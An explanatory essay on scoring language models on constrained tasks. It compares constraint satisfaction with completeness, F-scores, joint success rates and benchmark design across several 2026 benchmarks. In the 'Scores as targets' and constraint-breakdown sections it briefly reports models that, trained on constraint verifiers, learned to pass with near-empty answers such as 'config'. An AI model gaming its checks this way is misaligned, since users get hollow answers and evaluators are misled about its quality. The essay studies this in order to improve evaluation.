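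A parallel from business planning shows that a high satisfaction rate can say little about the rest of an answer. *ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 200 planning problems, each with constraints to obey and a quantity to optimize, such as cost. In the facility location problems, a model decides which warehouses to open and which customers each one serves. Of the 120 plans for these problems, 102 (85%) met every constraint, the highest rate among the ten types of problem. None of the 102 came within 0.1% of the lowest possible cost, and the median plan cost 9.4% more than necessary.

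The scores have the same structure, although low cost isn't the same as completeness. When the models had to decide how many units of each product to make, 83% of the plans met the constraints, close to the 85% for warehouses, and 57% of all plans both met the constraints and came within 0.1% of the best possible profit. A reader who saw only the 85% and 83% would think the models were about equally good at both tasks.

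Image generators show a similar gap. *InfoSceneBench* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) checked posters, diagrams and other images that contain text. Of the 1,057 images that passed the text check, 49.1% failed at least one other requirement, such as the layout or the colors of labels.

### Different faults, different repairs

Both faults occur in answers to *DeepSearchQA*, the set of 900 web-search tasks by Gupta and colleagues, which covers 17 fields.

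One question asks which major US airports improved their punctuality ranking between 2023 and 2024, within certain limits. GPT-5 Pro found a spreadsheet that appeared to contain the data, couldn't open it, and stopped. Google's Gemini Deep Research Agent met the same obstacle but continued with other sources and got part of the list. Another question asks which botanists in a library's manuscript collection never held a certain professorship. GPT-5 Pro found the botanists but failed to remove those who had held it. A tool for opening spreadsheets would help with the first question but not the second, where the model needed to check each name against the condition.

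The obvious way to fix omissions is to search more. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, ran the same questions with different search limits. In *DeepSearchQA search results on OpenRouter* (2026), the share of fully correct answers from GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's search, rises from 45% with one search turn allowed to 67% with five and 75% with 25. In one failed run, a model had to find the universities that appeared in three rankings. It named Harvard and Yale but missed Columbia, Princeton and Stanford because it never searched separately for one of the rankings. Its satisfaction rate was 100% and its completeness was 40%. A developer who knew only that the answer had failed couldn't tell whether the model should search more or filter more carefully.

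The claim is weaker for a model that simply knows too little about the subject, since better knowledge would raise both scores.

### Scores as targets

In the training experiments, models optimized only for constraint checks learned to pass them with answers such as "config". There is less direct evidence about optimizing only for recall, but *TaxoBench* suggests that this would reward longer lists, since the agent with the longest lists had the highest recall.

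Publishing both scores doesn't stop a developer from training on only one. It does let everyone else see the cost.

F1 looks like a safer target because it falls if either score gets very low. Gupta and colleagues use it as the main ranking score for this reason and write that it "strictly penalizes" agents that output large numbers of guesses. The penalty is milder than that suggests. For a list of *n* titles, *h* of them correct, and a reference set of *m*, F1 is 2*h* ÷ (*n* + *m*). If the model adds a title that has a probability *q* of being correct, the expected F1 becomes

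2(*h* + *q*) ÷ (*n* + *m* + 1)

This is higher than before whenever *q* is greater than *h* ÷ (*n* + *m*), which is half the current F1. Answer A, with 4 of the 8 novels and no errors, has an F1 of 0.667, so adding any title with more than a one-in-three chance of being right raises its expected F1. A title with a 40% chance would raise it to 0.677 while lowering the expected satisfaction rate from 100% to 88%. When F1 is about 20%, as it is for Kimi K3 on *TaxoBench*, adding a paper with an 11% chance of being right raises the expected F1. F1 discourages very unlikely guesses, but it still rewards many that are probably wrong.

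### What F1 and the all-correct rate leave out

Gupta and colleagues also sort every answer into one of four categories. A fully correct answer contains every wanted item and nothing else. An answer with extras contains every wanted item plus at least one wrong one. A partly correct answer contains some but not all of the wanted items, with or without errors, and a fully incorrect answer contains none. The figures below for partly correct answers were calculated by subtracting the other three categories from the total.

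| System | Fully correct | Complete, with extras | Partly correct | Fully incorrect | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research Agent | 66.1% | 10.3% | 13.7% | 10.0% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 59.4% | 6.6% | 14.1% | 19.9% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 56.6% | 9.9% | 20.8% | 12.8% | 76.9% |
| o3 Deep Research | 44.2% | 11.7% | 23.9% | 20.1% | 66.5% |

GPT-5 had more fully correct answers than Gemini 3 Pro but a lower F1. Both models found every correct item on about 66% of the questions (the first two columns added together). GPT-5 included wrong items in 10% of those complete answers and Gemini in 15%, which accounts for GPT-5's small lead in fully correct answers. When the models missed something, GPT-5 usually had nothing right, while Gemini usually had part of the answer.

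Gemini is the better choice for someone who wants a starting point for further research. GPT-5 may be slightly better for someone who will use the list without checking it, although its lead is within the margin of error. Neither F1 nor the all-correct rate would give both people the information they need.

The four categories don't show how close a partly correct answer came. A list of seven planets with no errors is partly correct, and so is a list of one planet and 20 moons. Average precision and recall would help to distinguish these cases. The benchmark's scoring method includes both, but the main results give only F1. The share of answers with extras can also mislead. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest share in the test, at 1.9%, mainly because it found everything on fewer than 15% of the questions and so had few complete answers to which extras could be added.

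Published scores labeled DeepSearchQA have risen a great deal since the paper came out in January 2026, but they don't all use the same measure. LLM Reference, a site that tracks benchmark results, listed Kimi K3 at an F1 of 95.0% in July. LLM Stats, a similar site, listed Claude Opus 4.8 at 93.1% in June without naming the measure. OpenRouter counts only fully correct answers, and the best result in its November 20 snapshot is 77.0%, for Claude Opus 5.

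Part of the gap between 95% and 77% arises because OpenRouter's models could read only excerpts from search results, not whole pages. The choice of measure could account for much of the rest, since the leading system's all-correct rate in the original paper was 16 points below its F1.

The all-correct rate makes sense as the only score if software will act on the list without anyone looking at it. But the rate depends heavily on how long the correct lists are. A model that finds each item 95% of the time, with independent failures and no wrong items, gets 77% of five-item lists right, 36% of 20-item lists and 8% of 50-item lists. On *TaxoBench*, where the average list has 53 papers and the best agent found a quarter of them, almost every answer would score zero, so the rate could no longer rank the agents. The rate also gives zero to both the answer with two of the five universities and a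 blank answer.

### Choosing a weight

F1 treats precision and recall as equally important. A weighted F-score doesn't have to. With *P* for precision (here the satisfaction rate) and *R* for recall (completeness), it is

F*β* = (1 + *β*²) × *P* × *R* ÷ (*β*² × *P* + *R*)

A *β* of 1 gives F1. At *β* = 2, recall has four times the weight of precision, and at *β* = 0.5, precision has four times the weight of recall. Unequal weights separate the three answers about 1970s novels, which all have the same F1.

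| | Satisfaction rate | Completeness | F0.5 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 100% | 50% | 0.833 | 0.556 |
| Answer B | 50% | 100% | 0.556 | 0.833 |
| Answer C | 60% | 75% | 0.625 | 0.714 |

The holiday reader could use F0.5 and the librarian F2, and each would get a sensible ranking. But a public benchmark has to use one weight for everyone, and on *TaxoBench* the top-ranked agent depends on that weight.

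| Agent | F1 | F2 | F3 | F5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 24.4% | 22.2% | 21.5% | 21.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 19.7% | 20.4% | 20.6% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.4% | 20.7% | 22.1% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 12.1% | 17.6% | 20.7% | 23.2% |

With F1 or F2, o3 is the best agent. With F3, GPT-5.6 Sol is slightly ahead, and with F5 it practically ties with Qwen3.8-Max, which came last by F1. A *β* of 5 gives recall 25 times the weight of precision, which is extreme but perhaps right for someone who must not miss a paper. If a company chose the weight after seeing these results, it could make its own agent look best. Readers can calculate the F-score for any weight from precision and recall, but they can't recover those two scores from F1 alone.

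An F-score doesn't suit the court order at any weighting, because a gain in one measure can make up for a loss in the other. Covering more of the trial could raise the score of an article that names the witness.

### Joint success rates

A joint success rate doesn't allow such trades, because a response has to pass both tests. Chen, Li and colleagues used an early version of this rule in *Controllable Text Generation with Language Constraints* (2022). They asked models to write about a topic while avoiding part of it, such as British citizens but no politicians. A text passed only if it stayed on topic and mentioned nothing banned. Staying on topic is a much weaker test than completeness, since naming one suitable person is enough. But the results show what a joint rate can and can't reveal. (One set of tasks came from WordNet, a database of words, and the other from Wikidata.)

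| Model and tasks | On topic | Obeys the ban | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, WordNet | 86.8% | 25.2% | 12.0% |
| InstructGPT, WordNet | 82.6% | 66.4% | 49.0% |
| GPT-2 XL, Wikidata | 38.6% | 63.0% | 18.4% |
| CognacGen without its name guide, Wikidata | 11.2% | 96.8% | 10.4% |

The last row is CognacGen, the paper's proposed method, without the component that guides it through multi-word names. This version almost always obeyed the ban but rarely wrote about the topic. GPT-2 XL did the opposite on the WordNet tasks. Their joint rates are 10.4% and 12.0%, so a table with only the last column would make these opposite faults look alike.

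GPT-2 XL's 12.0% is also the lowest joint rate that its other two scores allow. This is because Chen, Li and colleagues built the WordNet tasks so that the banned subject is always part of the topic, as cars are part of vehicles. A text that mentions a banned car therefore counts as on topic, and the joint rate for these tasks is the on-topic share minus the share with violations. For the Wikidata tasks, the same subtraction would give GPT-2 XL 1.6% instead of the actual 18.4%, so the joint rate adds information there.

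*ConstraintBench* also has two models with nearly equal joint rates. Claude Opus 4.6 produced plans that were both valid and within 0.1% of the optimum on 21.5% of the problems, and GPT-5.2 did so on 21.0%. Claude's plans met all the constraints on only 49% of the problems, compared with 64% for GPT-5.2, but Claude's valid plans were more often optimal. Claude therefore has more to gain from producing valid plans more often, while GPT-5.2 has more to gain from improving plans that are already valid. For Claude, a place to start is the 13 responses that the benchmark couldn't use, probably because the model ran out of tokens.

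A joint rate also depends on the pass mark the grader sets. For the warehouse problems, the rate is 0% if a plan must be within 0.1% of the lowest cost and 23% if it must be within 5%. Few companies would reject a plan for costing half a percent too much. Tso and colleagues publish results for four such limits, so readers can apply their own. In free text, a pass mark for completeness is just as arbitrary. An explanation that covers nine points out of ten passes if the mark is 90% but fails if it is 100%.

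### Is completeness too subjective?

A skeptic could still object that completeness is a matter of opinion for open-ended text. Kimi K3 has an F1 of 95.0% on *DeepSearchQA* and 19.7% on *TaxoBench*, which differ in their tasks, test conditions and reference sets. The questions in *DeepSearchQA* have definite answers, which reviewers checked through independent research. The reference set in *TaxoBench* is a survey's list of citations, which reflects what one group of authors thought worth including, and a different group would have made a different list.

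*TaxoBench* also shows how much a score can depend on the reference. For 10 of the surveys, two people with a background in the field each sorted the cited papers into a tree of categories. One standard measure compares which papers end up in the same group (100% is perfect agreement and 0% is what chance would give). On this measure, one annotator scored 70% against the published survey and the other 23%, although both had done competent work. On another measure, which compares the chain of categories above each paper, they scored 55% and 53%. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues could see that the gap between annotators depended on the measure because they had paid two people to do the same task.

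A benchmark for free text can do the same with its rubrics. If two experts write rubrics for the same question and a model's completeness is 80% under one and 50% under the other, the score is too unreliable to rank models that are close together. It can still detect large losses, because any reasonable rubric for explaining a piece of code would score the answer "config" close to zero.

Satisfaction scores also involve some judgment. When judge models assess whether a response meets constraints on style or content, their verdicts agree only moderately after a correction for chance. Leaving out completeness is a judgment too, because a benchmark that ignores omissions in effect gives them a weight of zero. Some benchmarks for open text already measure coverage separately. Guestrin Lab's *DeepScholar-Bench Leaderboard*, for systems that write up related research, lists one score for how many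 key findings the text covers and another for the accuracy of its citations.

### When one number is enough

The two scores are identical when the model gives exactly as many answers as the reference set contains, because each wrong answer then takes the place of a right one. This happens when a question has one right answer and the model gives one answer, or when a user asks for the five Great Lakes and gets five names.

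One score can also be enough when the other is uninformative. Satisfaction doesn't distinguish between models when a decoder enforces the constraint. For a poem about the sea, there is no sensible reference set for measuring completeness, so a grader can report satisfaction, preferably with a quality rating.

A single number also works for a single purpose if someone knows how much each error matters. Suppose the librarian spends one minute removing a wrong title and 20 minutes tracking down a missing one. Correcting Answer A would take her 80 minutes, Answer B 8 and Answer C 44. This total is a better guide than an F-score because its weights come from her work and it measures the time she would spend. Missing titles don't matter to the holiday reader, so the same calculation favors Answer A.

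Some benchmarks choose a measure for each type of task. According to the research group Epoch AI, FutureSearch's DeepResearchBench, a web research benchmark, uses precision for some categories of task, recall or F1 for others, and a right-or-wrong score for the rest. This is sensible within a category if the measure fits what users need from that task. An average across the categories is harder to interpret, because a rise of two points could mean fewer errors, fewer omissions or both.

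F1 or a joint rate is a reasonable choice for sorting a leaderboard, and the satisfaction rate and completeness can go in the next two columns.

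## Designing a benchmark that measures both

The designers of a benchmark that reports both scores have to decide what to count, what a complete answer contains and how to treat special cases such as blank answers. They should settle these rules before running any model, because several of them can reverse a ranking of models. In *Constraints Are Graphs, Not Chains*, Su and Zhang (2026) fixed every success criterion in advance for a study of puzzles and planning tasks.

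### Units and references

The item rate suits lists, and the all-constraints rate suits output that other software will read. If designers publish every verdict in a file, anyone can calculate these two rates and the per-constraint rate, so designers don't have to choose one.

The choice of reference depends on the request, and each kind needs its own audit.

| Reference | Best for | Main risk | Audit |
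|---|---|---|---|
| Closed list | Books, papers, events | Missing or wrong entries | Check a sample of entries, and compare the list with a second catalogue |
| Parts named in the prompt | Diaries, reports with fixed sections | Parts that are present but empty | Read a sample of the parts |
| The model's unconstrained answer | Measuring what a constraint costs one model | Errors and padding count as content | Check the facts, and compare two unconstrained answers |
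| Rubric | Explanations and advice | The author's taste | Have two people write rubrics for the same questions |

Abdin and colleagues checked *KITAB* with a web search, which could find a missing book only if a model had named it. A second catalogue can reveal others. Suppose the benchmark's catalogue lists 40 books by an author, a second lists 45, and 36 are in both. The first then has 80% of the books in the second. If it also has about 80% of everything the author wrote, the author wrote about 50 books, 10 of which are missing from the benchmark's catalogue. More are probably missing, because the same obscure books tend to be absent from both catalogues.

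### One matching rule for both scores

For each title in a list, a grader has to identify the book and decide whether it meets the constraint. The grader can be lenient when identifying the book, ignoring a missing subtitle or a leading "The", as long as the same leniency applies to both scores.

Leniency about the constraint itself causes more trouble. Suppose an author has 6 titles with exactly four words and 11 with three or five words, and a user asks for the four-word titles. The table gives satisfaction, then completeness, for two possible answers.

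| Rule | The 6 exact titles | All 17 titles |
|---|---|---|
| Exact count for both scores | 100%, 100% | 35%, 100% |
| One-word tolerance for both scores | 100%, 35% | 100%, 100% |
| Tolerance for satisfaction only | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |

Only the exact count ranks the better answer first. Applying the tolerance to both scores, as *KITAB* does, ranks it last. The prompt should state any tolerance. When the facts about a book are uncertain, for example because two catalogues give different publication years, it is fairest to leave the book out of both scores.

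A benchmark also needs a rule for books with several titles. In *KITAB*, *Gödel, Escher, Bach* counts as ending in both "h" and "d", because the dataset also contains the version with the subtitle *An Eternal Golden Braid*. A model that uses only the short title would leave the book out of a list of titles ending in "d", and its completeness would fall. The benchmark can avoid this by giving each book one official title and including that title in the prompt when the test supplies a list of books.

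### Blank answers and length limits

Designers can give a blank answer full marks only when the reference set is also empty. They can also tell the model to write "none" if no items qualify and "unknown" if it can't tell. Technical failures need a separate code. Artificial Analysis retries a failed request up to 30 times and then reviews it by hand, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

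A length limit can make full completeness impossible. If a user asks for up to five of an author's eight novels from the 1970s, even a perfect answer contains only 63% of them. The grader should divide the number of correct items by the limit or the size of the reference set, whichever is smaller, so that five correct novels score 100%.

With free text, the designers first have to find out how many rubric points fit within the length limit. Suppose the rubric has 10 points and the limit is 100 words. If the fullest answer that careful writers can produce covers 6 points, a model that covers 4 scores 67% (4 of 6) instead of 40% (4 of 10). If a model later covers 7, the designers should raise the maximum to 7 and rescore every model.

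A limit on output tokens is different, because the user never asked for it. It should be well above the length of the longest complete answer, and the results should include how many answers reached it.

Scoring completeness with a rubric can favor long answers, since every extra sentence may earn another point. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health advice, adjusts for length. In the version that Artificial Analysis runs, a reply loses 2.99 percentage points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and gains the same amount for every 500 below. A reply of 4,000 characters therefore loses about 12 points. But if the bonus applies to replies of any length below 2,000 characters, a one-word reply that met no rubric item would gain about 12. A benchmark that copies this method should give no bonus to replies with almost no content.

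### Runs that isolate a cause

A low score on its own doesn't reveal what went wrong. Four extra runs can help, provided that each changes only one thing.

| Extra run | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The same request without the constraint | Whether the constraint caused the loss |
| The same request with the source material | Whether the model lacked the information |
| One item at a time | Whether the model can apply the constraint at all |
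| Write freely, then rewrite | Whether the model can express the content under the constraint |

The benchmark should include at least two runs without the constraint to control for ordinary variation. For lists, removing the constraint can create new errors. Abdin and colleagues found that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave a larger share of irrelevant titles when asked for all of an author's books than when asked for only those that met a constraint.

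Supplying the source material is the simplest test for missing knowledge, but *KITAB* also raised the output limit when it did so. GPT-4 could write up to 1,000 tokens when it had the list of books and only 400 when it worked from memory, so some of the rise in its completeness may come from the higher limit.

When Abdin and colleagues tested GPT-4 on single titles, it got every publication date right. Its errors when picking titles by date from a full list therefore probably arose while it was working through the list. The sample was small, with about 60 judgments on dates and about 40 on city names. GPT-4 scored 56% on city names, which could easily be chance, since answering "yes" every time would score 50%.

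Unlike the comma experiment, a write-then-rewrite run should use one-step and two-step prompts that ask for the same thoroughness, and its grader should count the surviving content as well as the words.

An easy addition is to have a program rewrite the unconstrained answer. If it deletes every comma, the result satisfies a comma ban and keeps every fact, although some sentences will be hard to read. A comma ban therefore doesn't require any loss of content, so any omissions are due to the model rather than the constraint. This test doesn't extend to a rule that no word may occur twice, because a program can't satisfy that rule with a similarly mechanical edit that keeps every fact.

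### Trivial baselines

Before testing any model, designers should run at least three programs that have no understanding of the request to see how well they do.

| Baseline | Satisfaction | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Blank answer | Depends on the rule for blanks, and passes bans such as "no commas" | 0%, apart from queries with an empty reference set |
| Everything copied from the supplied list | The share of candidates that qualify | 100% |
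| Text that meets only the constraint | Near 100% | Near 0% |

If any of them gets a good headline score, the benchmark needs a different score or different queries.

*Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (Zhou and Shbita, 2026) reports an IFEval baseline that answered every prompt with "AAA". It scored 17.55, close to the 19.72 of GPT-2, an early language model. It passed mainly on formatting constraints such as limits on length.

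The same problem affects tests that look harder. In September 2026, Su and Zhang reported that simple rules, without any language model, reached the published scores on three of five standard constraint benchmarks. One is a set of small Sudoku puzzles whose clues allow only one valid grid, so software that enforces the rules finds it whatever the model predicts. The other two involve coloring a graph and placing chess queens so that none attacks another. The expected answers for both follow a fixed procedure, and short rules reproduced all 309 colorings and all 405 queen placements that were checked.

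The published baseline for a fourth benchmark, on planning meetings, scored zero only because of how it broke ties. One model did about 21 points better than a random valid schedule, and another did worse.

The three-in-five share comes from puzzles and planning tasks for diffusion models, which fill in text in any order, so it isn't evidence about free-text benchmarks. The method still applies to them. Su and Zhang also built tasks for which they could calculate the baselines exactly. In an arithmetic task with 96 possible expressions, guessing succeeds 1.0% of the time and the best fixed template 13.2%. The best model reached 9.4%, which might look like modest skill without the template baseline. In a task on linked data records, two models scored 92.0% and 96.4%, while the best template scored 1.6%.

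### Choosing a judge

A benchmark should use code for every check that code can do, and ask a judge model narrow questions about the rest. A question like "Does the answer name the year?" works better than "Is this a good answer?", partly because the constraint can't influence the judge's verdict.

Rating a constrained answer against the unconstrained one is more likely to reveal missing content than rating it alone, though it can exaggerate small differences. Designers should use the same judge throughout, because judges use the scale differently. In the comma experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the unconstrained answers average scores of 7.1 to 8.2, while GPT-4o mini gave them 8.7 to 9.2. Yet Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found that both judges ranked the three models' losses in the same order.

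A single judge may also favor models from its own developer. To reduce this bias in its test on medical records, Artificial Analysis takes the majority verdict of three judges from different companies, which triples the number of verdicts. For another benchmark, it permanently assigns each rubric check to one of three judges. Each check then needs only one verdict per response, and the same judge applies it to every model.

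A judge's scores can also vary between runs. Zhou and Shbita report that on ComplexBench, a benchmark of prompts with several constraints, scores for the same outputs varied by up to 2% when the same judge regraded them. Running the judge twice on one sample and comparing it with human graders on another shows how small a difference the benchmark can detect.

### Uncertainty for paired scores

Satisfaction and completeness come from the same answers, so their errors are related. The simplest way to respect this is a bootstrap that resamples whole queries:

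1. Draw as many queries as the benchmark has, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each drawn query, keep every model's answer and all its scores together.
3. Recalculate every average and every difference between models.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

Resampling individual titles would make the results look too precise. Suppose 100 answers contain 10 titles each, and half the titles are correct. If the titles were independent, the satisfaction rate would have an interval of about ±3 points. But if the titles in each answer are either all correct or all wrong, there are only 100 independent observations, and the interval is about ±10 points.

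Related queries should stay together too. *KITAB* has about 21 queries per author, and a model that lacks information about an author will probably fail most of them, so the bootstrap should resample whole authors rather than single queries. Repeated runs of the same prompt should also stay together. Artificial Analysis runs 294 IFBench prompts five times each, but the 1,470 answers still cover only 294 prompts. At a score of 83%, treating all the answers as independent gives an interval of ±2 points, while counting each prompt once gives ±4.

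The bootstrap also shows how often one model is ahead on both scores at once, which two separate intervals can't show. If this happens in 97% of the resamples, a reader can be fairly confident that the model is better at both.

Joint success is pass or fail for each response, so only the queries on which two models get different results can show which is better. Suppose two models get the same result on 158 of 200 queries, only the first passes on 30 of the others, and only the second passes on 12. An exact McNemar test, which Su and Zhang used for such pairs, calculates the probability that 42 fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly, which is about 1%.

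### Breakdown by constraint

An average over all constraints can hide where the damage occurs. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* breaks down the effects of training on verifiers by constraint family. Constraints on individual words had both the largest gain in satisfaction and the largest drop in response quality, and answers to those prompts became much shorter. Grouping IFBench's constraints into a few families is sensible because 58 constraint types in about 300 prompts leave only 5 to 10 examples of each.

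Scores for small groups also vary more from run to run. On a sample of IFEval prompts, Balachandran and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro's results disagreed across three identical runs 14% of the time. They estimate that this moves single-category scores by 1 to 4 points.

The benchmark should break down results by constrainedness within each constraint type. In *KITAB*, GPT-4 did worse on most types as constrainedness rose, but better on titles that end in a given letter or contain a city's name. Abdin and colleagues have no full explanation for this difference. One possible cause is that a query that no book matches has a constrainedness of 100%, and a blank answer to it may count as fully correct. The benchmark should group such queries separately.

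When Abdin and colleagues pooled all types, the results formed an S-shaped curve, partly because queries for titles without a city or a person's name are all at the easy end. A reader could mistake a difference between types for an effect of constrainedness.

Wording can affect scores as much as type does. Zhou and Shbita cite a test in which IFEval scores fell by up to 61.8% after researchers reworded or reordered the prompts. Each request is worth giving in two or three wordings, with those wordings resampled as a group in the bootstrap.

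### A sample results table

Two hypothetical models, P and Q, each answer 200 requests for an explanation. Every request has one constraint and a rubric of 10 points. A response counts as a joint success if it meets the constraint and covers at least 8 of the points. Every request has a good answer, so a blank response scores zero on every measure.

| | Satisfaction rate | Completeness | Joint success rate | Words per answer, without blanks | Empty answers |
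|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 96% | 58% | 28% | 120 | 1% |
| Model Q | 76% | 74% | 68% | 290 | 16% |

P almost always meets the constraint but omits about 40% of the points. Q gives a usable answer more than twice as often as P, although it left 32 of the 200 requests unanswered. When Q answers, it meets the constraint 90% of the time and covers 88% of the points. Q broke the constraint in 16 responses and P in 6. Q is still the better model for most users, unless a broken constraint does serious harm.

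Each column prevents a mistake.

| Column removed | Likely conclusion | What the full table shows |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction rate | Q is better whenever it answers | Q's answers break the constraint three times as often as P's |
| Completeness | P may only just miss the 8-point mark | P covers fewer than 6 points on average |
| Joint success rate | The models are about equally good overall | Q succeeds at both far more often |
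| Words per answer | P doesn't know the subjects well | P may simply stop too early |
| Empty answers | Q needs training on constraints | Two thirds of Q's failures on satisfaction are blanks |

P may be stopping too early, but the length column doesn't prove it. An easy test is to ask P for 290 words. If its completeness rises to Q's level, P could have produced the missing content in the first place. A leaderboard that showed only the first column would put P ahead by 20 points.

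### What leaderboards report in late 2026

The best-known leaderboard for constraints, from Artificial Analysis, measures satisfaction rate but not completeness or quality. It ranks models on IFBench by the share of responses that meet every constraint under the looser checks. It also reports cost, speed and token use, with answer tokens listed separately from reasoning tokens, so readers can at least look for suspiciously short answers.

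IFBench has also lost some prominence. In August 2025, Artificial Analysis added it to its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into one score. On May 11, 2026, Ai2 published an article on why Artificial Analysis used the benchmark. Artificial Analysis removed it from the index in June, in an update that gave more weight to agent tasks, but still runs it on new models. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* criticizes the company, along with several developers' technical reports, for judging instruction following by IFBench scores alone.

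The criticism is fair for IFBench, but the same company takes omissions seriously elsewhere.

| Benchmark | Task | Main score |
|---|---|---|
| MLCR-AA | Answer questions about long medical records | Share of responses that are both complete and accurate |
| AutomationBench-AA | Carry out office work in several programs | Share of objectives completed, or zero if the agent breaks a prohibition |
| ITBench-AA | Find the causes of a computer failure | Precision if the answer includes every cause, otherwise zero |
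| AA-Omniscience | Answer factual questions | Accuracy and hallucination as separate scores |

MLCR-AA comes closest to the sample table because it shows completeness and accuracy next to the joint rate. AutomationBench-AA handles the blank-answer baseline well. An agent that does nothing breaks no prohibitions, but it scores zero because it completes no objectives.

ITBench-AA penalizes omissions more heavily than extras. Of the three answers about 1970s novels, B, which lists all 8 novels and 8 wrong ones, would score 50%, and the other two would score zero. An agent that listed every component of the system would also score above zero, but only slightly if the system is large.

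The measures reported tend to depend on the type of task. In their 2024 evaluation, Balachandran and colleagues reported satisfaction, completeness, irrelevant titles and the all-correct rate for book lists, but only two satisfaction rates for IFEval, with no measure of the answers' content. Zhou and Shbita compared six evaluations of instruction following, including IFEval and ComplexBench, and concluded that none gives useful feedback on why a model failed.

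Adding a completeness score to IFBench would increase the number of model runs by about 20%, since Artificial Analysis already collects five answers per prompt and would need one more with the constraint removed. Writing and checking rubrics for the 294 requests would take more work than the extra runs.
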